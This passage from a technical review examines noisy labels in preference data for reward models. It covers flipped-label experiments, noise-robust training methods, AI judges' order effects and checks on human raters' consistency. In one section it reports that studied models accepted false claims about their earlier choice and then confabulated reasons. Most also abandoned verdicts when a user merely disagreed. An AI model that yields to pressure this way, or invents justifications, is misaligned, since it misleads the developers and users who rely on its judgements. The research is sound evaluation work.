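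Wang, Zheng and colleagues then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest margins did worse than guessing, and flipping the labels in those tenths improved them. Models trained on the next two tenths learned almost nothing. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that conflicted with its model's predictions, and a chatbot trained on the altered dataset improved more than one trained on the original.

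If Wu used signed margins from a similar model, most of the "hard" flips would have made the labels match the clean model's predictions. A model trained on those labels should then have agreed with the clean model more often than usual, yet it disagreed on 40% of pairs. Mixing up the two groups in the code would produce this pattern, but that is speculation, and Wu may have used a different measure.

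Until someone repeats Wu's test with a stated definition of closeness, it is weak evidence that errors on close pairs are especially harmful. Most errors in the scaling-law simulation were also on close pairs, and the model still learned. But those errors were milder, because even the closest pairs had the right label at least half the time, whereas Wu flipped every label in the group.

### Errors already in the original labels

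Wu's flips added to the mistakes HH-RLHF's raters had already made. Wu estimates that the raters were wrong on 10% to 15% of pairs, based on their 63% agreement with Anthropic's researchers. That estimate looks too low. If the researchers and raters were equally accurate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of 25%. For the raters to be wrong on only 10% to 15% of pairs, the researchers would have to have been right on just 66% to 69%, compared with 85% to 90% for the raters.

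Wu's participants agreed with the HH-RLHF labels in 56.1% of their choices. If we again assume equal skill, this implies an error rate of about a third, though the participants may have had different preferences from the original raters.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an even higher estimate in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels at odds with a model's predictions, flagged 39% of HH-RLHF. But they count 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they seem to have judged each response separately. A mediocre response can be correctly preferred to a worse one and still look mislabelled when judged alone. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how many comparisons are wrong.

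If 25% of the labels in Wu's data were wrong before any were flipped, flipping 16.3% would raise the share of wrong labels to about 33%, not 41%, because some flips would correct wrong labels. The test labels would contain errors too. If those errors are random, a perfect model would score 75%, and a one-point change in measured accuracy would correspond to a two-point change in real accuracy. DeBERTa's 4.5-point loss at 30% flips would then be a real loss of about nine points.

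Wu suggests that if many labels are unstable, real datasets may already be close to the point where the margin halves. But the flip rates count only the labels reversed after starting from HH-RLHF's original ones, which already include its raters' changes of mind, careless clicks and random guesses. The clean model was trained on those original labels, so its margin already reflects that instability, and counting it again as flips would exaggerate the damage. To reach the halving point, a dataset like this would need at least another 16% of its labels reversed, for instance by recording errors, and nobody has shown faults on that scale in human preference data.

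### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

Wu argues that constructed preferences produce structured errors, which resist correction methods designed for random ones. The simplest of those methods assumes that every label has the same known chance e of being flipped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a version called Robust DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

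In the example from the first section, where A scores one point more than B, the loss is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for one favouring B. With e at 10%, the corrected losses are 0.19 and 1.44. If A is the true choice and 10% of the labels are flipped, the average corrected loss is (0.9 × 0.19) + (0.1 × 1.44), or 0.31, the same as the original loss with no flips. The correction breaks down as e approaches 50%, because the divisor approaches zero.

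A single flip rate works badly if, say, raters make most of their mistakes on long answers. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate flip probability for each pair, using the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the margin between the two responses. Their method inserts this probability into the flip formula at the start of this section and alternates between improving the estimates and training the chatbot. If the estimated probability is above one half, training can push the chatbot towards the response marked as rejected.

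They tested the method by flipping labels according to features of each pair, then measured accuracy on clean test labels.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| HH Golden | 0% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| HH Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

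Robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO when 40% of labels were flipped, which supports Wu's claim about methods that assume random errors. But Xu and colleagues' method recovered almost everything, so at least some structured errors can be corrected.

The test favoured the method, however, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of formula that the method uses to estimate them. They made the estimation harder by giving the estimator only length, but length explained most of the flips, and the estimated and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.935. Without added flips, the chatbot's win rate was almost the same as that of the best competing method, 0.15 points lower on UltraFeedback and 0.35 points higher on HH Golden. The method may therefore do little for the errors that real datasets already contain.

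Other methods make weaker assumptions about where the errors are. Pan and colleagues compare each label with the labels of similar responses and leave out the ones that fit worst. If the developer expects 20% of labels to be wrong, the method trains on roughly the best-fitting 80%. After full reinforcement learning with the resulting reward models, a Qwen chatbot scored 0.745, 0.268 and 0.684 on three safety tests, compared with 0.727, 0.217 and 0.658 after ordinary training on the same faulty labels. These gains are modest, and another AI model did the scoring.

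*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped HH-RLHF labels according to length, so that shorter responses were marked as preferred too often, and tested a method that doesn't model the errors. It still did better than several methods designed to handle wrong labels.

Li, Kethireddy and Das also found evidence that supports Wu. They trained simulated robots to walk and run from preference labels with several kinds of structured error. A leading method for filtering out wrong labels deteriorated badly in some cases, and methods without a filter outperformed it in most. But structure didn't always make errors harder to find. For one robot, the filter worked better when flipped labels were tied to large differences in joint force than when labels were flipped at random.

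A correction method also has to distinguish errors from real preferences. The labels alone may not be enough to do this, as with non-attitudes. Xu and colleagues prove that their method finds the right answer, but only if its estimates of the flips are accurate. Pan and colleagues warn that theirs may fail when errors follow a pattern that looks like a real preference.

Order effects are easier to correct than length effects because a developer who randomises the order knows that position is unrelated to quality. Length can mislead a rater, but it can also be a good reason to prefer one answer.

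## AI judges as a replacement for human raters

Replacing human raters with AI judges removes choice blindness in a narrow sense. An AI judge usually compares two responses in a single call and keeps no memory of the comparison. Nobody shows it a false record of its choice that it could accept.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't remove wrong records. A program still has to extract the verdict from the judge's text, and the judge never sees what the program stored. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, describes a serious fault of this kind. One rule for reading a model's choice sometimes returned the option the model had just rejected. This happened in 17.1% of the responses that could be used to check the rule, slightly more than the share of flipped labels that halved DeBERTa's reward margin in Wu's experiment. But such a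 fault is fairly easy to find with an AI judge, because a developer can compare a sample of its written answers with the stored verdicts.

### Telling a model that it chose the other response

Wu simulated the swap by turning the single comparison into a conversation. Fifteen models from eight companies each compared 200 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and explained their choices. In the next message, Wu told the model it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A", when it had picked B) and asked for its reasons. A control message used the same wording but named the response the model had picked.

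Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. The low end of that range is uncertain because the two AI models that classified the replies disagreed on 4.2% of them.

When a model accepted the statement, its explanation could closely resemble human confabulation. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 picked response B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the false statement, it praised A for directly addressing the request and faulted B for a confusing tangent.

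Wu then repeated the test with first answers that contained only the choice and no reasoning. Acceptance of the false statements rose significantly in four models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six models caught nearly every false statement with or without the reasoning. Wu concludes that some models detect the change by shallow text matching instead of monitoring themselves.

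The rise is hard to interpret because the original choice was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 could have detected the user's error by rereading one short line. It may have treated the message as a request to argue for response A, much as some people in the photograph experiment knowingly explained pictures they hadn't chosen. The test is also only an analogue of the human effect, because Wu's human participants had to remember their choice, while the models could reread it. A closer human equivalent would keep the rater's original click highlighted on a page that described the opposite choice.

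Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their first preference was weak, where "weak" means that the model had picked the response HH-RLHF's raters rejected. People often disagree about these pairs, so a model could easily be confident in such a choice. The result therefore doesn't establish that uncertainty makes models more suggestible.

In a third condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but disagreed with it, saying the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. Wu left out the other two models because a coding error had added a false statement about their choice to the disagreement.

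An AI judge that switches sides when a user disagrees hasn't failed to notice anything. On a question of taste, the user's opinion is a legitimate reason to reconsider, but it can hardly justify changing the verdict nine times out of ten. A judge that works in a single call doesn't face this pressure unless the prompt reveals which answer the developer expects. A prompt could do this by mentioning which response came from the company's newest model.

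Developers have since replaced most of the models Wu tested, which included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Nobody appears to have repeated the false-statement test on the leading models of late 2026, so the acceptance rates shouldn't be applied to them.

### Answers that a model takes to be its own

A stricter test changes the model's recorded answer instead of having a user misdescribe it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test in a larger study of when models change their answers.

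In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, picked one of two possible latitudes for a city and then answered again. Its first answer was either visible or replaced with "xx". Some versions also included the answer and accuracy of a second, imaginary model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first one was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When its first answer was visible and no second model's answer was given, Gemma never changed it.

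The effect depended on whose answer Gemma was told it was seeing. When the visible answer was attributed to another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when no answer was shown. Psychologists call a similar tendency in people choice-supportive bias.

The researchers then replaced correct answers with wrong ones in a trivial task, picking the even number out of two. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and kept it in the remaining cases, although advice from the imaginary model may have contributed to some of these.

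Gemma was also too easily swayed by disagreement. Suppose it is 90% confident and a model that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%

Gemma should therefore keep its answer. But when it couldn't see its first answer, it switched more than half the time at any confidence below 96%. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule.

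These biases matter if a developer has a judge review its own verdict or lets several judges debate. A new call that leaves out the first verdict gives a more independent second opinion. Kumaran and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and o1-preview were more likely to keep an answer when it was visible, but those models are old now too.

Some newer evidence concerns altered output, though not choices between responses. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models, including several Gemma 4 models, by replacing every "the" with an unrelated word as the models wrote. Fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that something had substituted a word. Gemma 3 27B explained the word "scarf" in its answer by saying it had been trying to be playful.

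A typo or a joke is a reasonable guess for a model that finds a stray word in its own text, though such an explanation looks like confabulation. All 19 models also became less certain about their next words after a swap, including those that rarely commented on it. Similarly, some people's pupils widened after swaps they didn't mention.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) provides evidence that at least one model can do more than the shallow text matching Wu describes. Llama 3.1 70B could partly recognise when someone else had written the start of its answer. Its reports depended on a stored representation of what it had intended to write about. When the researchers overwrote this representation to fit the inserted text, the model stopped reporting the insertion.

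### Order effects in recent judges

The order of the responses affects every judge that compares two of them, unlike a false statement about an earlier choice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this effect in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts had compared. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would pick the first response half the time. The table shows how far seven of the judges departed from half, and how often they agreed with the experts on pairs where the experts picked a winner.

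| Judge | Released | Departure from 50% (points) | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.2 | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.4 | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.8 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 8.3 | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 9.4 | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 12.5 | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 19.2 | 81.0% |

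Agreement with people barely varies in this table, while the order effect varies almost a hundredfold, so a developer who checks only agreement could easily miss the order effect. Repeating the comparison in the same order wouldn't reveal it either. The two judges with the largest order effects had test-retest scores of 0.99 out of 1. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models might behave differently in normal use.

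A small order effect on one task doesn't guarantee a small one elsewhere. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from an even split by 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that on a set of summaries, 908 of the model's verdicts depended on the order. In 794 of those cases it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times.

Claude Opus 4.6 looked almost unbiased on MT-Bench, but was very sensitive to order in *Tampered ML*, a test by Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026). They took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and added a flaw to each, typically changing about 2% of the text. A judge had to pick the sounder design. Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so its verdict must have changed with the order for about 46% of pairs.

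The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 did better, judging 78% to 79% of pairs correctly in both orders and 86% to 88% of single comparisons correctly. These figures exaggerate how often order matters in general, because the researchers had removed pairs that were easy for some models. When a judge was right in only one order, it tended to be the order with the sound design first, which suggests an order effect rather than random inconsistency.

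The judges' reasons sometimes reversed along with their verdicts. When one tampered design left failed cases out of a win-rate calculation, a judge called this a red flag in one order and a perfect solution in the other. Opus 4.6 could usually recognise the planted flaw even when its verdict changed with the order. When it was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct verdict identified the flaw 92% of the time.

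Rastogi tested more directly whether stated reasons affect choices. When a model said it rejected a candidate answer because its profile lacked a fact, such as a film's director, Rastogi added the fact and asked again. Across six open models, this changed choices more than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile. But the irrelevant sentence changed choices more when added to that profile than when added to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. The stated reason seems to matter somewhat, but so does adding text to the rejected candidate's profile.

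### Running every comparison in both orders

A developer can ask an AI judge the same question twice without boredom or memory affecting the second answer. AI judges are also cheap. At the April 2026 price of $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, reading 100,000 pairs in both orders would cost about $1,000 if each comparison took 1,000 tokens, plus the cost of the judge's written output. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that put the cost of AI feedback at about a tenth of the cost of human feedback.

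The simplest policy is to keep a verdict only if the judge picks the same response after the order is reversed, and to call the pair a tie otherwise. This can discard a lot of data. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 55.6% of pairs in one dataset, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. GPT-4o-mini did so for 78.7% of pairs in another dataset, so the policy would keep only about a fifth of its verdicts.

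Recording a tie when an AI judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses can discard correct verdicts. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), this policy raised one Gemini Flash model's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 4.7 points, but it lowered every judge's score by 3 to 13 points on adversarial pairs with a clear right answer. A judge that picks the right response in only one of the two orders gets half the credit on average, but none if the developer records a tie.

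*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that this inconsistency is less serious than it looks, because it is concentrated in close pairs, which contribute least to a ranking of chatbots. That is reassuring for a developer comparing the overall quality of two chatbots, but less so for a developer training a reward model on tone. Many of the pairs used to train for tone may be close, and dropping the inconsistent ones could remove much of the relevant data.

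Scoring each response separately avoids order effects, but the evidence on its accuracy is mixed. He and colleagues compared the two formats in ten older models, and separate scores agreed with human labels more often in every case they could test. For GPT-4, agreement on harmlessness was 79.1% with separate scores and 55.6% with direct comparisons, but the formats were practically equal on helpfulness. In *Tampered ML*, separate scoring was 4 to 19 points less accurate for every model. A judge probably needs to see both texts to notice a difference of a few words, but can recognize a harmful response without a comparison.

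The question format can also change which option wins. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a written description of someone's preferences and asked about flights, flats and hotel rooms. One question asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and another asked how much one offer's price would have to change to make it as attractive as a second offer.

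For example, suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for room A and $250 for room B. If A costs $200 and B costs $180, A is worth $100 more than its price and B is worth $70 more, so B would have to be $30 cheaper to match A. If the model instead estimates that B could cost $10 more and still match A, that answer favours B, which contradicts its first two estimates.

The two kinds of answer differed by more than chance in 85% of comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8 and 83% for GPT-5.5. Clear reversals were much rarer and occurred in six of 48 comparisons for Opus 4.8 and one of 48 for GPT-5.5. Ford and colleagues had already averaged 15 answers to each question, so asking more often wouldn't remove these differences.

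This audit concerned prices, not chatbot responses. It shows that a model's answers can depend on the form of the question even when nobody has pressured the model. It doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because it had no human comparison group, and people's answers also changed when Dsouza and Kovatchev switched them between ratings and comparisons.

### Shared errors and the need for human labels

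A panel of AI judges helps most if its members make different mistakes. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian and colleagues report how many of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) were right in both orders on each of 1,858 pairs. On average, each model did so on 69% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 53 pairs at most, but they all failed on 290.

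Some of those pairs were faulty, and human reviewers accepted only two-thirds of the ones they checked from this group. That still leaves about 190 sound pairs that every model judged incorrectly. The models would make some of the same errors on difficult pairs even without a shared bias, but the researchers also found recurring mistakes in the models' reasoning, such as treating a more detailed or conventional design as more rigorous. A majority vote of the three models would have been right on 72% of pairs, hardly better than one model alone.

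Human raters share biases too, but hiring a different group of raters brings in people with different backgrounds, while AI judges from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Comparing AI judges with each other also can't reveal a preference they all share but people don't, so detecting one requires human labels.

Cai and colleagues worked out how many human labels a developer might save by using AI judges. They collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with the responses shown in both orders, then estimated and removed each judge's order effect. This wasn't enough to make the judges' preferences match people's, so they used human comparisons to correct the remaining differences.

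Their theory compares two ways of ranking N chatbots with n human comparisons. One uses only the human labels. The other takes the scores the judges broadly agree on and uses the human labels to rescale them. When n is large, the expected errors are roughly:

human labels alone: (N − 1) / (2n)

rescaled AI scores: Δ + 1 / (2n)

Here Δ is the mismatch with human preferences that rescaling can't remove. With 20 chatbots and no mismatch, the AI scores reduce the error by a factor of 19. But collecting more human labels doesn't reduce Δ if the developer uses them only for rescaling. If Δ were 0.01, human labels alone would give the better ranking after about 900 comparisons.

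Cai and colleagues therefore also tested a method that relies more on the human labels when the AI scores fit them badly. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on chatbot answers, the method ranked 20 chatbots well with few human labels. With human labels alone, it took about 800 comparisons to reliably produce any ranking. The savings may be smaller for a reward model, which has to score individual responses to new prompts as well as rank a fixed set of chatbots.

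## Ways to check and improve preference data

Developers still need human labels to find out where AI judges go wrong, so they need to know roughly how far to trust those labels. No single check can catch every problem, because a rater who changes their mind and a program that reverses an answer can produce the same label.

| Possible fault | Check | Trials on preference data |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's answers are unstable | Repeat some pairs days later | Small trials, such as the 75 repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
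| Order influences the rater | Randomise the order and repeat some pairs reversed | Several, including *PARIKSHA* |
| Wording influences the rater | Ask the same thing in two ways | Harm ratings and a driving game, but not chatbot comparisons |
| The software stores the wrong answer | Show both responses with the stored choice marked, and ask the rater to confirm it | Only proposed |
| Raters accept wrong records | Swap a few choices, then tell the raters | One, by Wu |

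A confirmation page that shows both responses should be easier to use than the one in Wu's experiment. But it has to load the rater's choice from the database, because the browser's copy will look right even when the stored record is wrong. Some raters will change their minds on this page, so the developer should keep both answers and not count every correction as a software fault.

Checks on the rating page can't catch errors introduced later, such as a program treating the response marked "more harmful" as the preferred one. A developer can test for these errors without raters by having a script click known answers and checking that they reach the training file unchanged.

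### Consistency scores

Ghafouri and colleagues define four scores for each rater. In their notation, r_a(x, c) is rater a's answer to item x under condition c, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Temporal consistency is the share of repeated items that get the same answer both times:

Temp_a = (1 / |X_rep|) × Σ 1[r_a(x, c₁) = r_a(x, c₂)]

Here X_rep is the set of repeated items, and c₁ and c₂ differ only in time. Framing consistency (Frame_a) uses the same formula for items with two equivalent wordings, and order consistency (Order_a) uses it for pairs shown in both orders. The fourth score is a correlation between a rater's answers to different items about the same value, such as privacy:

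Cross_a = Corr(r_a(x), r_a(x′))

For ratings on a long scale, close scores can count as the same answer.

With two options, someone who clicks at random will score about 50% on the first three measures, so 60% is a poor result. The scores also need to be read together, because a rater who always clicks the left-hand response will have perfect temporal consistency if the repeats keep the original order, but an order consistency of zero.

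Ghafouri and colleagues suggest taking a weighted average of the scores or using only the lowest. Using the lowest is harsh when each score comes from only a few items, because the lowest of four noisy estimates will usually be too low.

None of the scores can detect a rater who consistently interprets a question differently than intended, because two raters who understand "helpful" differently can each repeat all their own answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria, and testing whether the same items work differently for different groups. An easier remedy is to replace "helpful" with narrower questions about whether a response is accurate, complete or clearly written.

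An audit in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows why it isn't enough for raters to be consistent with themselves. Raters scored pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale for form, meaning and an overall judgement. They saw some pairs again much later, in reverse order, and their scores were highly consistent. But the correlation between different raters' scores was only 0.47 for the overall judgement and 0.45 for meaning, compared with 0.69 for form. The raters may have had steady but different opinions, or different ideas of what "meaning" covered.

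The audit also included pairs of identical responses to check that raters recognised them as identical. In a preference task with no tie option, such pairs would show position bias, as the identical stockings did in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. A rater who keeps choosing the response on the right can't be choosing it for its quality.

Rewording is harder to do well because the two versions must mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues reject "accurate" and "accurate and complete" as a pair because the second adds a criterion. They accept "rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "how dangerous is this prompt?", but that pair is more doubtful. A racist joke could be harmful without being dangerous, so a rater could reasonably score it differently on the two questions.

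### Repeating 5% of 10,000 comparisons

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate the cost of repeating 5% of the items when five raters each judge 2,000 pairs at $0.50 per judgement. Each rater repeats 100 pairs, and the 500 extra judgements add $250 to the original $5,000.

If raters give the same answer on 80% of 500 repeats, the standard error for the whole dataset is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 76.5% to 83.5%. If raters have stable preferences and make independent errors, each label matches the rater's preference about 89% of the time (86% to 91%). This estimate is precise enough to tell a fairly good dataset from a poor one. Halving the margin of error would take 2,000 repeats and cost $1,000.

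Estimates for individual raters are much less precise.

| Repeats | Approximate margin of error at 80% agreement |
|---|---|
| 500 (all five raters) | ±3.5 points |
| 100 (one of the five) | ±7.8 points |
| 20 | ±17.5 points |
| 10 | ±25 points |

Fifteen to 20 repeats are enough to find very poor raters, but too few to estimate one rater's consistency reliably, although Ghafouri and colleagues say they are enough for that. If a developer requires 14 matching answers out of 20, someone clicking at random will pass about 6% of the time, and someone whose true agreement is 80% will fail about 9% of the time. But 20 repeats can't reliably separate a rater whose true agreement is 70% from one at 80%. If each rater did 200 comparisons, a 5% repeat rate would give only ten repeats per rater, which is too few even by Ghafouri and colleagues' standard.

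One recommendation for showing raters the same item twice is to put at least 20 other items between the two showings, and to use separate sessions where possible. A gap of several days is safer still, because raters may remember their first answers.

The developer must also choose which pairs to repeat. A random selection gives the best estimate for the whole dataset. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of which actions people want a robot to take, every participant instead repeated the same 20 scenarios out of 1,800. This makes comparisons between people fairer, because nobody gets a harder set than anyone else.

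Repeating comparisons is an inefficient way to measure whether raters generally favour one position. If the order of responses is random, the 10,000 original labels are enough to estimate how often raters choose the first response, with a margin of error of about one percentage point and no extra judgements. Repeats with the order reversed are still useful for finding individual raters who strongly favour one position.

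### Repeats compared with expert checks

The usual alternative is to have an expert relabel a sample of each rater's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare the two methods with a simple model. A rater considers each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. When careful, the rater gives a different answer on the repeat with probability δ/2. The expected agreement rates are:

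with the rater's own earlier answer: 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

with an expert: 1/2 + ηc/2

Here c measures how strongly raters and the expert lean the same way, averaged over the pairs. For one pair, it is 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), where p is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first response and q is the chance that the expert does. If both are 60%, c is 0.04. A perfectly careful rater would then agree with the expert 52% of the time, barely more often than someone choosing at random. If δ is 0.1, the same rater would repeat their own answer 95% of the time.

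Liu and colleagues calculated how many of each rater's labels an expert would have to check in four preference datasets, in some cases using reward models to estimate how people would choose. Three of the datasets required roughly 100 to 500 checks per rater to reach a reasonable error rate. The fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner, required far fewer. They point out that a company able to pay experts for hundreds of checks per rater could have the experts label the data instead.

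The case for repeats depends on δ being small, which Liu and colleagues assume. A 60–40 split might come from people with firm but different views, or from people who each pick the first response 60% of the time. In the second case, people would agree with themselves only 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16), and repeats would be no better than expert checks. The 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could come from participants who were always careful, with a δ of 0.64, or from participants who were careless on 64% of pairs, with a δ of zero.

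A low score therefore doesn't prove that a rater is careless, which matters if pay depends on the score. Liu and colleagues show that pay rising steadily with measured quality works better than a single bonus for passing a threshold. With n checked labels, the company's shortfall from an ideal contract shrinks in proportion to 1/n with steadily rising pay and 1/√(n log n) with the bonus. But if the measure is self-agreement, raters could earn more by always choosing the longer response, which would make them very consistent but make their labels worse.

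### Changing what raters can answer

Recording how strongly a rater prefers a response has some direct support. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained reward models with three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. Writing d for the reward margin, σ for the logistic function and m for preference strength (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better", 3 for "much better"), the losses are:

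- ordinary: −log σ(d)
- margin: −log σ(d − m)
- scaled: −m log σ(d)

The margin version pushes the two scores further apart when the preference is strong. The scaled version has much the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. On RewardBench, the ordinary and margin versions both scored 91.5 and the scaled version scored 92.7. When training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness, the ordinary version scored 92.7, the margin version 93.0 and the scaled version 93.7. The gain is modest and uneven. The scaled version trained from scratch did better on hard chat (83.5 against 80.3) but worse on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9).

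Strength ratings can also help a developer decide which labels to keep. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only "much better" judgements for its reward model because "slightly better" ones were less repeatable. That left 291 of the 673 judgements with a winner. The remaining labels are probably less noisy, but the model's accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on close comparisons.

There are reasonable arguments for and against giving raters a "no preference" option. Wang and colleagues left it out, which may have made raters compare responses more carefully. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, and a "no preference" option might have hidden some of those small differences. But forcing a choice also turns non-attitudes into labels that look like preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting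 raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty.

Ties can be useful in training because they indicate that two responses should get similar scores. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) compared datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pairs were ties. Including some ties worked better than including none. When every pair was a tie, the reward model could fit the data by giving every response the same score, so it learned nothing useful.

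Researchers disagree about how to handle ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) adds the probability of a tie to the Bradley-Terry model and reports benefits, but acknowledges that it had no real human preference data with ties. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* objects that this approach adds a setting that developers must tune, and that predicting the probability of a tie is more useful for football than for reward models.

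The wording of the option matters too. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the middle of the scale covers both responses that seem about equal and cases where the rater is unsure. Separate buttons would distinguish a rater who finds two poems equally good from one who can't follow either of two proofs. Only the first rater's answer gives useful information about the responses.

Having several raters judge each pair reduces random errors. If each label is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. But 10,000 judgements would then cover only 3,333 pairs, compared with 10,000 pairs at one rater each. Adding raters also doesn't test whether any one of them would give the same answer a week later.

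A developer can also lose information when combining raters' answers. Wang and colleagues averaged their raters' scores and dropped any pair whose average rounded to zero, including pairs where two raters thought Response 1 was slightly better and the third thought Response 2 was slightly better. Dropping these pairs avoids training on doubtful labels, but the two-to-one split may have accurately reflected the raters' opinions.

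Wu also proposes, but didn't test, calibrating raters' confidence, running tournaments with consistency checks, and requiring raters to state their criteria before choosing. A tournament could reveal contradictions, such as a rater preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But a rater choosing at random would contradict themselves in only a quarter of such sets of three comparisons, so the developer would need many sets per rater.

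Asking raters to state their criteria before they choose prevents them from inventing criteria afterwards to defend the choice, but it could also change what they choose. A rater who has just written "accuracy and completeness" may feel obliged to pick the fuller answer, even if they would rather receive the shorter one. A developer with fixed guidelines may want this, but it would be a problem in a study of public taste. A test could randomly assign raters to state criteria before choosing, after choosing or not at all, then compare how often each group makes the same choice when shown a pair again and how well its labels predict a new panel's choices.

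### Recalling a choice before seeing it again

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues tested whether careful questioning helps people notice a swap. They repeated the face experiment with 30 management and engineering students, using 15 pairs of faces and up to three swaps per person. After two of the swaps, participants saw the wrong photograph and explained their choice in the usual way. After the other swap, the interviewer put the photograph face down and helped them recall how they had chosen.

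The interviewer asked participants to picture the two faces again and describe what they had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer was not supposed to mention any feature of the faces, and avoided asking participants why they chose a face because that question tends to produce justifications. After 17 to 45 minutes, participants turned the photograph over.

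| When participants detected the swap | With guided recall (25 swaps) | Without it (48 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Only in later questioning | 12 (48%) | 11 (23%) |
| Total | 20 (80%) | 16 (33%) |

The paper gives slightly different trial counts elsewhere (24 swaps with guided recall and 46 without), but this hardly affects the result. The definition of detection matters more, because the 80% includes people who identified the swapped photograph only when questioned at the end of the experiment. A labelling system would benefit most from immediate objections, and the difference in those (32% against 10%) is only borderline significant even if all the trials were independent.

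The interviewer also knew which photographs were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that this couldn't have affected the result much, because the interviewer gave no hints about the faces, which they could check in the recordings. Hints from the interviewer's tone or expression are harder to rule out.

The experiment also changed two things at once. Participants in the guided condition described their choice before seeing the wrong face, while the others described it with the wrong face in front of them. Some of the improvement may have come from the order of events, or from spending half an hour thinking about one picture, rather than from the interview technique. A third condition, in which participants wrote a short description of their choice before turning the photograph over, would help separate these explanations.

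That condition would also be the most useful one for labelling. Interviewing raters about 10,000 comparisons would take more than 2,800 hours, even at 17 minutes each. Asking raters for one sentence before showing them the stored choice would take much less time and leave something written to compare with the label. Nobody appears to have tested whether it would help raters notice when the stored choice is wrong.

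### Removing inconsistent raters

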